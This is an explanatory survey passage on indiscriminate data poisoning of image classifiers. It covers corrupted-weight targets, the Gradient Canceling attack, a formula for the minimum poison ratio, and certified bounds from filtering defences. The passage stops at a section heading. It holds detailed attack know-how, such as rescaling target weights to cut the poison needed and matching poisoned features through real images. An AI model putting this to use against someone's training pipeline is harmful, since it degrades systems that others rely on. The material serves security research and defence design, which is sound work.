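To corrupt trained weights $w$, the attacker adds a step $a$ along the gradient of the loss, the opposite of the direction ordinary training takes to lower the loss. The attacker then uses $w+a$ as the new weights. If only $n$ weights may change, the attacker picks those with the largest gradients.

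Sun and colleagues compared this with changes in random directions and proved that random changes are unlikely to come close to the worst case when there are many weights. To first order, a random change in a network with $k$ weights typically has about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the effect of a gradient-based change of the same length. With a million weights, it has about a thousandth of the effect. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, on ImageNet (1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 (ten classes).

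| Largest change to any weight | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, gradient | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 72.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.0001 | No real change | 62.2% | No real change | 93.3% |
| 0.001 | No real change | 22.2% | No real change | 36.1% |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% | 75.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The lowest figures match random guessing. Changing 100 weights by up to 1 each also reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0.1%, while random changes of that kind had no noticeable effect. The normalisation layers, which rescale the network's signals, were the most fragile. Convolutional layers were more fragile than fully connected ones, and earlier layers more fragile than later ones.

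Sun and colleagues point out that tampering with a network this way requires access to its stored weights, so the system's security would already have failed. A data poisoner has no such access. Lu and colleagues instead used the corrupted weights as a target for training. If an attacker can build poisoned data that leads training to those weights, the victim will corrupt the network by training on that data.

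### Corruption compared with poisoning

Lu and colleagues first measured how much corrupting the weights lowers accuracy on all ten MNIST digits. They give the size of a change relative to the clean weights, so 0.5 means a change half as long as the clean weight vector. For comparison, they ran TGDA (Total Gradient Descent Ascent), a poisoning attack without a target model, at a 3% poison ratio and measured how far it moved the weights.

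The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points. The clean accuracies are 92.35% for logistic regression, 98.04% for a three-layer network and 99.13% for a small convolutional network.

| Source of the change | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGDA poisoning (size of change) | 2.79 (2.45) | 1.50 (0.55) | 1.11 (0.74) |
| Gradient corruption, size 0.1 | 2.63 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
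| Random corruption, size 0.1 | 11.11 | 15.37 | 27.13 |
| Gradient corruption, size 0.5 | 22.55 | 20.03 | 24.78 |
| Gradient corruption, size 1 | 70.87 | 66.90 | 86.15 |
| Random corruption, size 1 | 67.69 | 65.27 | 79.87 |

The direction of a change to the weights matters more than its size. For logistic regression, corruption of size 0.5 moved the weights about a fifth as far as the poisoning did but lowered accuracy eight times as much. Lu and colleagues began by asking whether this gap arose because existing poisoning attacks were poorly optimised or because something prevents poisoning from producing such damaging weights.

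At size 1, corrupting the weights in a random direction did nearly as much damage as corrupting them in the gradient direction, and at size 0.1 it did far more. The gap on these models therefore exists because poisoned training moved the weights in an unusually harmless direction, not because the gradient direction is unusually harmful.

A victim with a 3% poison ratio still trains mostly on clean data, so training can move the weights far only in directions that hardly affect how well they fit that data. Suppose a pixel at the edge of the image is black in every clean example. The weight on that pixel has no effect on clean images, so a few poisoned images with a bright pixel there can change it a great deal without raising the clean loss. An even simpler example is multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by 3.45, which is a change of relative size 2.45 but alters no predictions.

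The advantage of random corruption at size 0.1 is harder to explain, and it conflicts with the findings on ResNet-34. One possible reason is that training stops where the gradient is close to zero, so the remaining gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a large step. Consistent with this, the error bound that Sun and colleagues proved for their approximation grows as the gradient shrinks. These models also have far fewer weights than ResNet-34, which makes a random direction less likely to miss the harmful ones.

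### What recommends corrupted weights as targets

Lu and colleagues give several reasons for using gradient corruption to make targets. Any poisoning attack changes a model's weights indirectly, so changing them directly gives an idea of how much damage is possible. The method works on any network with a gradient, and the attacker can adjust the target's strength with one number, the size limit. They consider flipped labels less effective at producing very damaging targets, but they don't report testing both kinds of target with the same attack.

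The other advantage of corrupting trained weights is that the target stays within a set distance of the clean model. This may help with neural networks, where training can end at many different sets of weights. The hidden units of a corrupted model keep roughly the same roles as in the clean one, so a victim who starts from the same random weights as the clean model might end up in that region anyway, though a victim who starts from different weights might not.

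However, a change of size 1 is as large as replacing every weight with zero, so "near" overstates how close the target is to the trained weights. Distance is also a poor guide to how much poison a target requires, because the poison has to offset the clean data's gradient at the target. Gradient corruption seems badly suited to finding targets that need little poison, since it moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The size limit restrains this increase but doesn't minimise it, whereas the adaptive recipe of Suya and colleagues is designed to find errors that raise clean loss as little as possible.

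Random corruption of size 0.1 would have been an interesting alternative, because on the convolutional network it lowered accuracy slightly more than gradient corruption of size 0.5 while moving the weights only one fifth as far. Lu and colleagues report no poisoning attack aimed at such a target.

### A procedure for picking the size

A larger change makes the target more damaging but also harder to reach. In an appendix, Lu and colleagues describe how to balance the two:

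1. Make a series of targets by corrupting the clean model with different size limits.
2. Calculate a minimum poison ratio for each target, and discard any target that needs more poison than the attacker has.
3. Run their attack, Gradient Canceling, on the remaining targets. It adjusts the features of the poisoned points by gradient descent until their gradients nearly cancel those of the clean data at the target.
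4. Keep the targets for which the quantity being minimised, half the squared length of the leftover gradient, falls below a tenth of its initial value when the poison ratio is close to the calculated minimum.
5. Of these, choose the one with the largest drop in accuracy on validation data.

The validation data are a held-out 30% of the training set, so the choice doesn't depend on the test set. The one-tenth cut-off is a rule of thumb.

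The appendix gives no results for the candidates, so it doesn't show how much the procedure improves on a fixed size or which size works best at a given ratio. The main experiments used size 1 for logistic regression to get a meaningful drop in accuracy. The targets for the two MNIST networks match the results for size 0.5.

The main experiments also depart from the procedure. Every target had a calculated minimum ratio of at least 98%, so an attacker with a 3% budget would have discarded them all at the second step. Yet with that 3% budget, attacks aimed at these targets did much more damage than TGDA. An attacker who cares only about the final error could skip the second and fourth steps, run the attack on every candidate, retrain, and keep whichever candidate produces the worst model on validation data.

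### The same attack with different targets

Two smaller experiments by Lu and colleagues provide better evidence on how much the target matters, because they change only the target and keep Gradient Canceling and the MNIST models the same. In one, they used the models that TGDA had produced at a poison ratio of 100% as targets. In the other, they halved all the weights of the corrupted targets. The table shows the points of accuracy lost at a 3% poison ratio, with the target's own accuracy loss in brackets.

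| Target | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model produced by TGDA | 2.66 (8.97) | 1.39 (5.49) | 0.98 (4.76) |
| Corrupted weights | 22.97 (70.87) | 6.10 (20.03) | 9.55 (24.78) |
| Corrupted weights, halved | 44.11 (70.87) | 9.29 (20.03) | 12.03 (24.78) |

Switching from the TGDA models to corrupted weights increased the damage four to ten times. With the TGDA models as targets, Gradient Canceling did slightly less damage than TGDA does at 3% (2.79, 1.50 and 1.11 points). Gradient Canceling's large advantage over TGDA in these experiments therefore seems to come almost entirely from the target rather than from a better way of building poisoned points.

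For both networks, aiming for the more damaging target did more harm, even though that target was harder to reach. Its calculated minimum ratio was 248% for the three-layer network and 98% for the convolutional one, compared with 95% and 49% for the TGDA models. For linear SVMs on Dogfish, by contrast, aiming for the mildest target did the most damage at a small budget. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to explain why their results disagree. In particular, the Dogfish targets were all made with one method, while the milder and stronger targets for the networks were made with different methods.

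For logistic regression, the target with fewer errors was harder to reach. It required a minimum ratio of 233%, compared with 115% for the other target. Large weights may explain this, since TGDA moved this model's weights by 2.45 times their original length at a ratio of only 3%.

Halving the weights helped in all three cases and nearly doubled the damage to logistic regression. A linear classifier makes the same predictions after halving, because every score shrinks by the same factor, and Lu and colleagues report no change in the networks' accuracy either. But halving makes the model less confident, which changes its loss. Under the logistic loss, halving the weights reduces the loss on a clean example with a margin of $-8$ from about 8 to about 4, while the loss on an example with a margin of 8 rises only from almost zero to about 0.02. When a target misclassifies most of the clean data,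 as the corrupted logistic regression does, halving should therefore remove much of its clean loss without correcting any errors. This fits the advice of Suya and colleagues to prefer targets with low clean loss.

Lu and colleagues give a similar explanation, that less confident models are easier to produce by poisoning. In these experiments they only tried halving the weights, so it isn't clear how far an attacker should shrink them. When the weights are very small, every margin is close to zero, so missing the target slightly could change many predictions, in either direction. This may have happened at a poison ratio of 100%, where the halved target for logistic regression led to a loss of 79.55 points, almost nine more than the target's own. Training must have ended at a different and even worse model.

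### Later uses of corrupted-weight targets

Many developers now train only a linear classifier, called the head, on top of a frozen feature extractor, a network that someone else has trained to turn images into useful lists of numbers. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) adapted corrupted-weight targets to this setting by corrupting only the head. They used a single gradient step and limited the squared length of the change to 1. The earlier limits are on the change's length relative to the clean weights, so they aren't comparable with this one.

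With a frozen extractor, training the head is a convex problem again, which removes most of the difficulty caused by training that can end at different weights. But the attacker needs poisoned features with particular values and can only supply images, and there may be no ordinary-looking image that the extractor turns into those features.

Two experiments tested this on CIFAR-10 at a 3% poison ratio. One used an extractor trained on the same images without labels, and the other used an extractor trained on ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 89.71% with the first and 93.03% with the second. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

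| What the attacker controls | Extractor trained on CIFAR-10 | Extractor trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| The head's weights (the target itself) | 36.56 | 43.64 |
| Features | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Images, without limits | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Images, kept similar to clean ones | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Images matched to the poisoned features | 6.30 | 7.21 |

With 3% poison, an attacker who could insert features directly would cause almost as much damage as the target model. With no limits on what the images looked like, the attack still worked well, but the images were meaningless noise, and in the first experiment their values were about 100 times larger than those of clean images. Most of the damage disappeared once the images had to resemble real ones.

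The last row shows feature matching, an attack that Lu, Yang and colleagues designed to recover some of it. They first find the poisoned features, then adjust real images until the extractor's output is close to those features. With the ImageNet extractor, this lowered accuracy by 21.53 points, but 12% of the poisoned images had abnormally large values, and removing them reduced the drop to the 7.21 points in the table. Other extractors and datasets showed a similar pattern. On PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes, the attack on images lowered accuracy by 11.03 points when the poisoned images had to resemble clean ones and by 15.33 with feature matching, compared with 50.13 for the target.

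Because the target hardly changes down each column, these losses reflect the limits on the images. The choice of target may still matter, since a milder target, or one with smaller weights, might require features that ordinary images can produce. Lu, Yang and colleagues used the same corruption step and size limit throughout, so their results can't show whether such a target would do better.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) used poisoning to test machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples without retraining the model from scratch. Poisoning makes a good test because the examples to be removed have a known harmful effect, which successful unlearning should undo. For the indiscriminate part of the test, they followed the Gradient Canceling procedure of finding a bad model and then altering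 a small share of the training images, but not their labels, so that the gradient vanishes at that model. They write that this makes the bad model a local minimum, but a zero gradient is not enough to show that.

One study tested eight unlearning methods on indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning, and on a fourth kind that adds random noise to images or text. Even when given the exact set of poisoned examples, no method could undo all four kinds. The target has a different purpose in this study. It needs to make the poisoned model measurably worse than a clean one, but it doesn't matter much whether another target would have made the model worse still.

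*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) uses Gradient Canceling as the baseline for a new poisoning attack, and describes the baseline's target as a model with low test accuracy whose weights are close to the clean ones. The strength of this baseline depends on its target. On MNIST at a 3% ratio, halving the target's weights raised the damage from Gradient Canceling by 26% to 92%, so an attack that narrowly beats it with one target might lose to it with another.

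## A threshold for which targets poisoning can reach (2023)

Halving a target's weights made Gradient Canceling more damaging, even though a linear classifier makes the same predictions with half the weights. So how hard a target is to reach must depend on more than its errors. Lu and colleagues derived a formula for the lowest poison ratio at which any attack could produce a given target. For two-class linear models, the formula is exact if the attacker can use any feature values. The formula uses only the gradient of the clean loss at the target, so an attacker can screen many targets without building poison or training a model.

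### Deriving the threshold

Take logistic regression with two classes and no regulariser. Dividing the zero-gradient condition by the number of clean examples gives

$$g_c+\epsilon\,g_p=0,$$

where $g_c$ and $g_p$ are the average gradients of the clean and poisoned points at the target $\theta^*$. A point with margin $m$ has the gradient $-yx/(1+e^m)$. Taking the inner product with $\theta^*$ turns each gradient into a number that depends only on the margin:

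$$\theta^{*\top}g_c=\epsilon\cdot\text{average over the poison of }\frac{m}{1+e^m}.$$

The fraction on the right is negative for negative margins. It rises to a maximum of about 0.2785 at a margin of 1.28 and then falls back towards zero, because the logistic loss hardly responds to points that the model already classifies correctly by a wide margin. No poisoned point can contribute more than 0.2785, so the attacker needs

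$$\epsilon\;\ge\;\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\theta^{*\top}g_c}{0.2785},\,0\right\}.$$

The inner product $\theta^{*\top}g_c$ is the rate at which the average clean loss rises when all the target's weights grow by the same factor. If it is positive, shrinking the weights slightly lowers the clean loss. The poisoned points must offset this effect, and each can contribute only a limited amount.

The part of the clean gradient at right angles to $\theta^*$ doesn't affect the threshold, because a poisoned point can have a large component in that direction, which changes its gradient but not its margin. Lu and colleagues prove that one suitable point, repeated often enough, produces the target whenever the ratio is at or above $\tau$. If the inner product is negative, any positive ratio is enough, but at small ratios the point's features must grow roughly in proportion to $1/\epsilon$.

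The same threshold follows from the argument Suya and colleagues use for their lower bound. They divide the target's excess clean loss over another model by the largest advantage that one poisoned point can give the target. If the other model is the target with its weights reduced by a tiny fraction $\delta$, its average clean loss is lower by $\delta\,\theta^{*\top}g_c$, and no poisoned point can give the target an advantage of more than $0.2785\,\delta$. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives $\theta^{*\top}g_c/0.2785$. Lu and colleagues point out that the general bound may be hard to compute even for logistic regression, whereas this special case requires only one gradient.

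The constant depends on the loss, and for the hinge loss it is 1 instead of 0.2785. The squared loss used in regression has no such limit, because a point's gradient keeps growing with its error, so an attacker can reach any target at any positive ratio. Lu and colleagues confirmed this on a small synthetic regression problem, where the poisoned points lay further from the clean data at lower ratios.

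A regulariser of strength $\lambda$ also pulls the weights toward zero. It adds $\lambda\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2$ to the threshold's numerator and subtracts the same amount from its denominator, which is 0.2785 without regularisation. If $\lambda\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2$ exceeds 0.2785, no amount of poison can produce the target.

Lu and colleagues tested the threshold for logistic regression on 200 noisy copies of the four points of the logical OR function. They tried a grid of targets that misclassify everything, and their attack lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% only when the poisoning ratio reached the target's threshold. Results were similar on synthetic data with ten features and on MNIST 1-7. The threshold predicted the attack's results less exactly as the number of features grew, which they attribute mostly to the attack converging less well.

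### Equal error at very different cost

Suppose each clean example has a single feature, which is 1 for positive examples and $-1$ for negative ones. A target with a weight of $-1$ misclassifies every example with a margin of $-1$. The inner product is $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx0.731$, so the threshold is $0.731/0.2785$, or about 263%. Changing the weight to $-0.1$ leaves accuracy at 0% but reduces the threshold to about 19%.

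| Target weight | Test error | Threshold with any features | Size of the poisoned feature | Threshold with features from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 263% | 1.28 | 272% |
| −0.1 | 100% | 19% | 12.8 | 111% |
| −0.01 | 100% | 1.8% | 128 | 101% |

The fourth column shows that a smaller poisoning budget requires larger poisoned features. A poisoned point has the most effect at a margin of 1.28, and when the weight is small, only a very large feature gives that margin. With a weight of $-0.01$, an attacker with a 3% budget could produce a model that gets everything wrong, but the poisoned features would be 128 times as large as the clean ones.

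The last column shows the threshold when the poison must stay within the range of the clean data. The most useful poisoned point is then a clean example with its label flipped. Its margin under the first target is 1, close to the ideal 1.28, so the restriction barely changes the threshold. Under the second target its margin is only 0.1, and the threshold rises from 19% to 111%. Shrinking the target further can't bring the threshold below 100%, because each flipped copy offsets at most one clean example. Most of the apparent reduction in the threshold from small weights therefore depends on extreme feature values.

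A limit on the range of feature values may hinder the attacker less when there are many features, since a point can stay within the range of every feature and still be unlike any clean example. When Lu, Yang and colleagues let the attacker insert poison directly into a classifier with 512 features, a 3% ratio was enough, and the poisoned features were only slightly larger than the clean ones. The unrestricted poisoned images still had pixel values about five times larger than normal, even at a 100% ratio.

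Lu and colleagues give an example of a harmless target with a high threshold. They train logistic regression on three points, then double the model's weights to get the target. The doubled model makes the same predictions as the clean one, yet reaching it takes a poison ratio of 67%. At 52%, Gradient Canceling failed with every learning rate they tried. Dividing the target's weights by 1.1 lowered the threshold to 51%, and the attack then succeeded at 52%.

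The constant 0.2785 had already appeared in work on machine teaching. In *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, Liu and Zhu (2015) worked out how many examples a teacher needs to produce an exact target when there are no other data and only the regulariser pulls the weights towards zero. For logistic regression without an intercept, trained on the total loss, the number is $\lambda\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2/0.2785$, rounded up. With $\lambda=1$, a weight vector of length 5 takes 90 examples and one of length 1 takes four. If the teacher cares only about the decision boundary, one example is enough, because they can choose a short vector that gives the same boundary.

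### A conflict with the clean-loss rule

Suya and colleagues recommend targets with low clean loss, but a target with lower clean loss doesn't always have a lower threshold. For example, two hypothetical targets for logistic regression could each misclassify 20% of the clean examples with a margin of $-1$. The first classifies the rest correctly with a margin of 1, and the second with a margin of 5.

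| | Correct examples' margin | Average clean loss | Inner product | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First target | 1 | 0.51 | −0.07 | 0% |
| Second target | 5 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 43% |

The second target fits the clean data better but requires far more poison. At the first target, larger weights would lower the loss on the correctly classified examples, so these examples push the weights outward and less poison is needed. At the second target, they have almost no loss left to reduce, so they provide little of this push.

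The clean-loss rule can still be right for the experiments that support it. Suya and colleagues limited pixel values to between 0 and 1 in those experiments, whereas a threshold of zero depends on the attacker's freedom to use enormous features. When features are limited, the sideways part of the clean gradient, which the threshold ignores, also adds to the poison needed. An attacker with limited features could use the threshold to rule targets out, but a low threshold would be weak evidence that a target needs little poison.

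### Several classes and neural networks

With more than two classes, a linear classifier has one weight vector per class, and the zero-gradient condition becomes a set of equations. Lu and colleagues add some of these equations together to get a single number, as before. For $c$ classes the constant becomes $W((c-1)/e)$, where $W$ is the Lambert function, defined by $W(a)e^{W(a)} = a$. The constant is 0.2785 for two classes, about 1.10 for ten and about 3.15 for 200.

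No attack can produce the target below the resulting threshold. The target may still be out of reach above it, because the sum can balance while the individual equations don't.

The condition is even weaker for neural networks, because Lu and colleagues apply it only to the last layer. The gradients of all the earlier layers must also vanish, and the attacker can't freely choose the last layer's inputs, because the earlier layers produce them.

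In their experiments, Lu and colleagues use the two-class constant for all models because they found it a much better guide to what their attack could reach. The reported thresholds are therefore about four times the proven minimum for ten classes and about 11 times the minimum for 200 classes.

One of the paper's results shows that the higher figure isn't a true minimum. TGDA, the poisoning attack without a target, produced a logistic regression model on the ten MNIST digits at a poison ratio of 100%. The two-class constant puts that model's threshold at 233%, so if its training had converged, the attack reached it with less than half the poison supposedly required. The ten-class constant puts the threshold at about 59%, which is consistent with the attack's success.

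### Damage below the threshold

Gradient Canceling starts with a random sample of clean training examples, keeps their labels and adjusts their features to reduce

$$\tfrac12\lVert g_c+\epsilon\,g_p\rVert^2.$$

Unlike the KKT attack by Koh and colleagues, the method works with any differentiable loss and adjusts every poisoned point separately.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when Lu and colleagues aimed this attack at targets made by corrupting trained weights. The last row is a 34-layer network on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and the other rows use datasets with ten classes. The proven minimum is calculated from the thresholds Lu and colleagues reported, using the constant for the correct number of classes.

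| Model and data | Target's own loss | Reported threshold | Proven minimum | 3% poison | 10% poison | 100% poison | Poison at the reported threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.87 | 115% | 29% | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.03 | 248% | 63% | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.78 | 98% | 25% | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 |
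| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 129% | 33% | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 108% | 10% | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 |

At the reported thresholds, every model's accuracy loss came within two points of its target's. But much smaller poisoning ratios also caused large losses. Logistic regression lost 63.83 points with 10% poison, which is 90% of its target's loss, although even the proven minimum for reaching the target is 29%. ResNet-18 lost 13.73 points with 3% poison, compared with 21.69 for its target.

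These results are consistent with the theorem because the threshold applies to reaching one exact weight vector, not to causing a given amount of damage. Many other weight vectors make the same or nearly the same errors, and some have far lower thresholds. In an extreme case from the worked example, a target that needs 263% poison makes the same predictions as one that needs 1.8%.

A defender who wants to show that an attacker with a given budget can't cause a certain amount of error would have to show that every model with that much error is out of reach. Lu and colleagues define success as reaching any member of a set of sufficiently bad models, but they acknowledge a reviewer's point that checking the set may not be computationally feasible. For two-class logistic regression with unlimited features, the threshold couldn't provide such a guarantee even if the whole set could be checked.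 Scaling down any target's parameters moves its threshold towards zero without changing its errors, so some version of the target is reachable at every positive poisoning ratio.

When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned MNIST images to the range of the clean data, the damage fell by between 38% and 58%, depending on the model and poisoning ratio. For logistic regression, raising the ratio from 10% to 100% added only about two points to the clipped attack's damage, which reached 28.99 points, less than half of the target's 70.87. Adding more poison evidently didn't make up for the loss of extreme pixel values, at least with this attack. A search designed around the pixel limits, or a target chosen with them in mind, might do more damage.

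Gradient Canceling's large lead over TGDA at a 3% ratio also narrowed with more poison, to about one point on ResNet-18 at 100%.

### Larger changes to the weights

The formula explains most of the trade-off that Lu and colleagues describe, in which a larger change to the trained weights gives a worse model but also a higher threshold. In the two-class case, a misclassified example adds 0.73 to the average behind the inner product if its margin is $-1$, 1.76 if it is $-2$ and 4.97 if it is $-5$. A correctly classified example subtracts at most 0.2785. A large step in the direction of the gradient creates new errors and makes existing errors more confident. Both effects raise the threshold, but only the new errors lower the model's accuracy.

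Rescaling the target afterwards can lower the threshold. When Lu and colleagues halved the weights of their MNIST targets, the reported threshold fell to 54% for logistic regression, 141% for the three-layer network and 42% for the convolutional one. The threshold for logistic regression fell by more than half because each error's contribution shrinks faster than its margin. An attacker can therefore choose the size of the corruption to get the errors they want, then choose the scale of the weights separately.

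Lu and colleagues tested what happens below the threshold by fixing the poison ratio at 100% on MNIST and aiming at targets made with different amounts of corruption. For targets with reported thresholds above 100%, the combined gradient stopped shrinking before it reached zero, so the attack failed to produce them. They also fixed the target and varied the ratio, and the attack again failed below the threshold. The size of the remaining gradient depended on how far the ratio was from the threshold.

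They take these failures as confirming the theory, but the proof covers only some of them. With ten classes, it rules out a target at a 100% ratio only if the reported threshold is above roughly 395%. When the reported threshold is lower, as with the three-layer network's 248%, the target may be unreachable or gradient descent may not have found the right poison. The OR experiment and the three-point example are stronger evidence, because the threshold is exact for two-class linear models.

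### How well the threshold measures difficulty

A threshold that doesn't limit damage could still help an attacker rank targets, but the results in the table offer little support for this across different models. ResNet-18 has a higher reported threshold than logistic regression or the convolutional network, yet poisoning at a 3% ratio did 63% of the damage its target would have done, compared with 32% and 39% for the other two. The models and datasets differ in many ways, so this isn't a fair test of ranking targets for a single victim. The halved targets provide a better test, and in all three cases the lower threshold went with more damage at 3%.

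Xu and colleagues ran a larger test, though for targeted attacks. For each image and each wrong class, they took one gradient step from the clean model, just large enough to produce the wrong prediction, and calculated the threshold for the resulting weights. They then compared these thresholds with the success rates of real attacks on CIFAR-10 that altered 1% of the training images.

For eight of the ten true classes, the wrong class that was hardest to induce had a higher average threshold than the one that was easiest. The exceptions were dogs and horses. The differences were small compared with the variation between images, and the standard deviation was larger than the average in most groups. The threshold therefore seems to contain some information about difficulty, but it would be unreliable for choosing between two individual targets.

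The average thresholds in that comparison were all between 0.04% and 0.34%, well below the attacker's 1% budget, but the average success rate in the hardest group was only 57%. This may be partly because the attacks could make only small changes to real images, while the threshold is calculated for poison with any features.

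## What the dataset and the defences allow any target to achieve

The threshold for one target does not determine how much damage the best target could do on a given dataset, and checking every model with high test error is infeasible. Steinhardt and colleagues instead derived an upper bound on the loss of whatever model the victim ends up with, so their bound applies to every attack, with or without a target.

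### How a certified bound works

The bound uses the quantity that the min-max attack minimises. For any model $\theta$ that the victim could have chosen, this is the average clean loss plus the most that the poison could contribute:

$$U(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

Training finds the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data, so the induced model's total loss is at most $U(\theta)$. Its clean loss is part of that total, so it can't exceed $U(\theta)$ either. Under the hinge loss, each misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so $U(\theta)$ also limits the share of clean training examples that the induced model misclassifies. This limit holds for every $\theta$, so the defender can run the min-max attack to look for the lowest one.

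Suppose a model has an average clean loss of 0.04 and a loss of at most 2 on any point that passes the filter. At a 3% poison ratio, no attack can raise the clean loss above $0.04+0.03\times2=0.10$, so at most 10% of the training examples are misclassified. If the attacker could add points with a loss of 20, the limit would be 0.64, which rules out very little.

A target whose average clean loss is above the limit is therefore unreachable, however the attacker found it, but a loss below the limit does not guarantee that a target is reachable.

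Steinhardt and colleagues turn this into an approximate limit on test error by assuming that training and test loss are close, and that the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter much. The victim must also find the lowest possible loss, which is only assured when training is convex. Because the calculation needs the clean data, they recommend it for assessing defences at the design stage rather than as a guarantee for a deployed system.

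### The bound with a filter

Their filter keeps a point only if it lies close to the true average of its class, both in straight-line distance and along the line between the two class averages. With this filter, the certified limits on error at a 30% poison ratio were 7% for MNIST 1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. Lowering the ratio can only lower these limits, so a better target can gain little at 3%. Without a filter, the 2021 attack by Suya and colleagues reached 15.7% error on MNIST 1-7 at a 30% ratio, using a target with about 15% error. If the approximations hold, the filter would prevent an attack from reaching that target.

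A real defender doesn't know the true class averages and has to estimate them from data that may include poison. Steinhardt and colleagues found that MNIST 1-7 stayed safe with estimated averages at poisoning ratios up to 5%, with an average clean loss of at most 0.12. But at 30%, their attack raised test error to 40% on MNIST 1-7 and 22% on Dogfish. The attacker put nearly all the poison in one place, which moved the estimated average of one class and rotated the line between the averages. The filter then accepted points far on the wrong side of the other class.

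The limits were much looser for the text datasets, where they were well above the damage any attack achieved. They are also loose without a filter. At a 3% ratio, Suya and colleagues (2023) calculated limits of 20.1% for MNIST 1-7 and 34.9% for Dogfish, while the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. They suspect the true maximum is well below these limits because hinge loss overstates the number of errors, but their calculation doesn't rule out a much better target on unfiltered data.

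Training and test error can also differ widely on Dogfish, which has more features than training examples. The attackers in the 2023 study knew the test set, and at a 3% poisoning ratio their best attack produced 31.8% error on the test data but only 6.5% on the clean training data. Suya and colleagues therefore considered both errors when they reported results for Dogfish. An attacker without the test set would probably cause less test error.

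### Separation, spread and the size of the admissible set

Suya and colleagues wanted to explain why the same attacks work much better on some datasets than on others. They began with a case they could solve exactly, in which each example has one feature and the two classes follow normal distributions with the same spread. The classifier chooses only where to put the boundary and which side to call positive. Every poisoned example's feature must lie between $-u$ and $u$.

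The best attack puts all its points at the two ends of that range, with the wrong labels. This either shifts the boundary or makes the classifier swap its two sides, after which most predictions are wrong. For example, with class averages at $-2$ and $2$ and a standard deviation of 1, the clean error is 2.3%. By the paper's formula, a 3% poison ratio raises it to only 2.4% while $u$ is below about 96. Beyond that, the sides swap and the error jumps to 97.7%. If the averages are at $-1$ and $1$, a $u$ of about 53 is enough to swap the sides. The jump may be less abrupt for a real classifier, which can shrink its weights, unlike this one.

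For data with many features, they measure three properties along the direction of the clean model's weights $\theta_c$:

- Separation is the distance between the two classes' average values of $\theta_c^\top x$.
- Spread is the standard deviation of $\theta_c^\top x$ within the classes.
- Size is the difference between the largest and smallest values of $\theta_c^\top x$ that an admissible point can have.

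They connect these properties to damage by using the clean model as $\theta$ in the bound. For an SVM whose boundary passes through the admissible set, no admissible point has a hinge loss above 1 plus the size, so

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\text{clean model's average loss}+\epsilon\,(1+\text{size}).$$

The clean model has a low loss when the classes are far apart and have little spread, and a small admissible set limits how much loss each poisoned point can add. Multiplying all the model's weights by a constant changes the measured separation, spread and set size without changing any prediction, so Suya and colleagues compare datasets by ratios of these measures.

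### The evidence across datasets

The table shows how much the best of four attacks raised a linear SVM's error at a 3% poison ratio, with no filter. MNIST 6-9 and 4-9 are other pairs of digits. Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3% of emails nearest the clean boundary.

| Dataset | Clean error | Increase (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1-7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
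| MNIST 6-9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4-9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Poisoning generally increased error less on datasets with higher ratios. Clean error was a poor predictor of the increase, since Filtered Enron had the lowest clean error and the largest increase, while Adult had by far the highest clean error and a small increase.

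Adult fits the pattern only because Suya and colleagues calculated the ratios from test examples that the clean model classifies correctly. With all test examples included, its ratio of separation to spread falls from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's. They argue, reasonably, that only correctly classified examples can become new errors. The ratios also don't rank every pair of datasets correctly. Under logistic regression, Adult had a lower ratio of separation to spread than Dogfish (4.62 against 5.03), yet its error rose less (2.5 points against 6.8).

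Suya and colleagues let the poisoned images in MNIST 1-7 have pixel values above 1, which enlarges the set of points an attacker can use without changing the clean data. The increase in error grew from 2.4 points with a maximum pixel value of 1 to 4.9 with a maximum of 3, 7.8 with a maximum of 5 and 15.6 with a maximum of 10. This is good evidence that the size of the set matters in itself, although real images can't have such pixels.

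In the other experiment, they replaced examples far from the boundary with copies of examples near it. The increase in error grew from 2.4 to 8.1 points as the ratio of separation to spread fell from 6.25 to 4.55. The ratio of separation to size also fell by about half, so the experiment can't distinguish the effects of the two ratios.

### How much room this leaves for choosing a target

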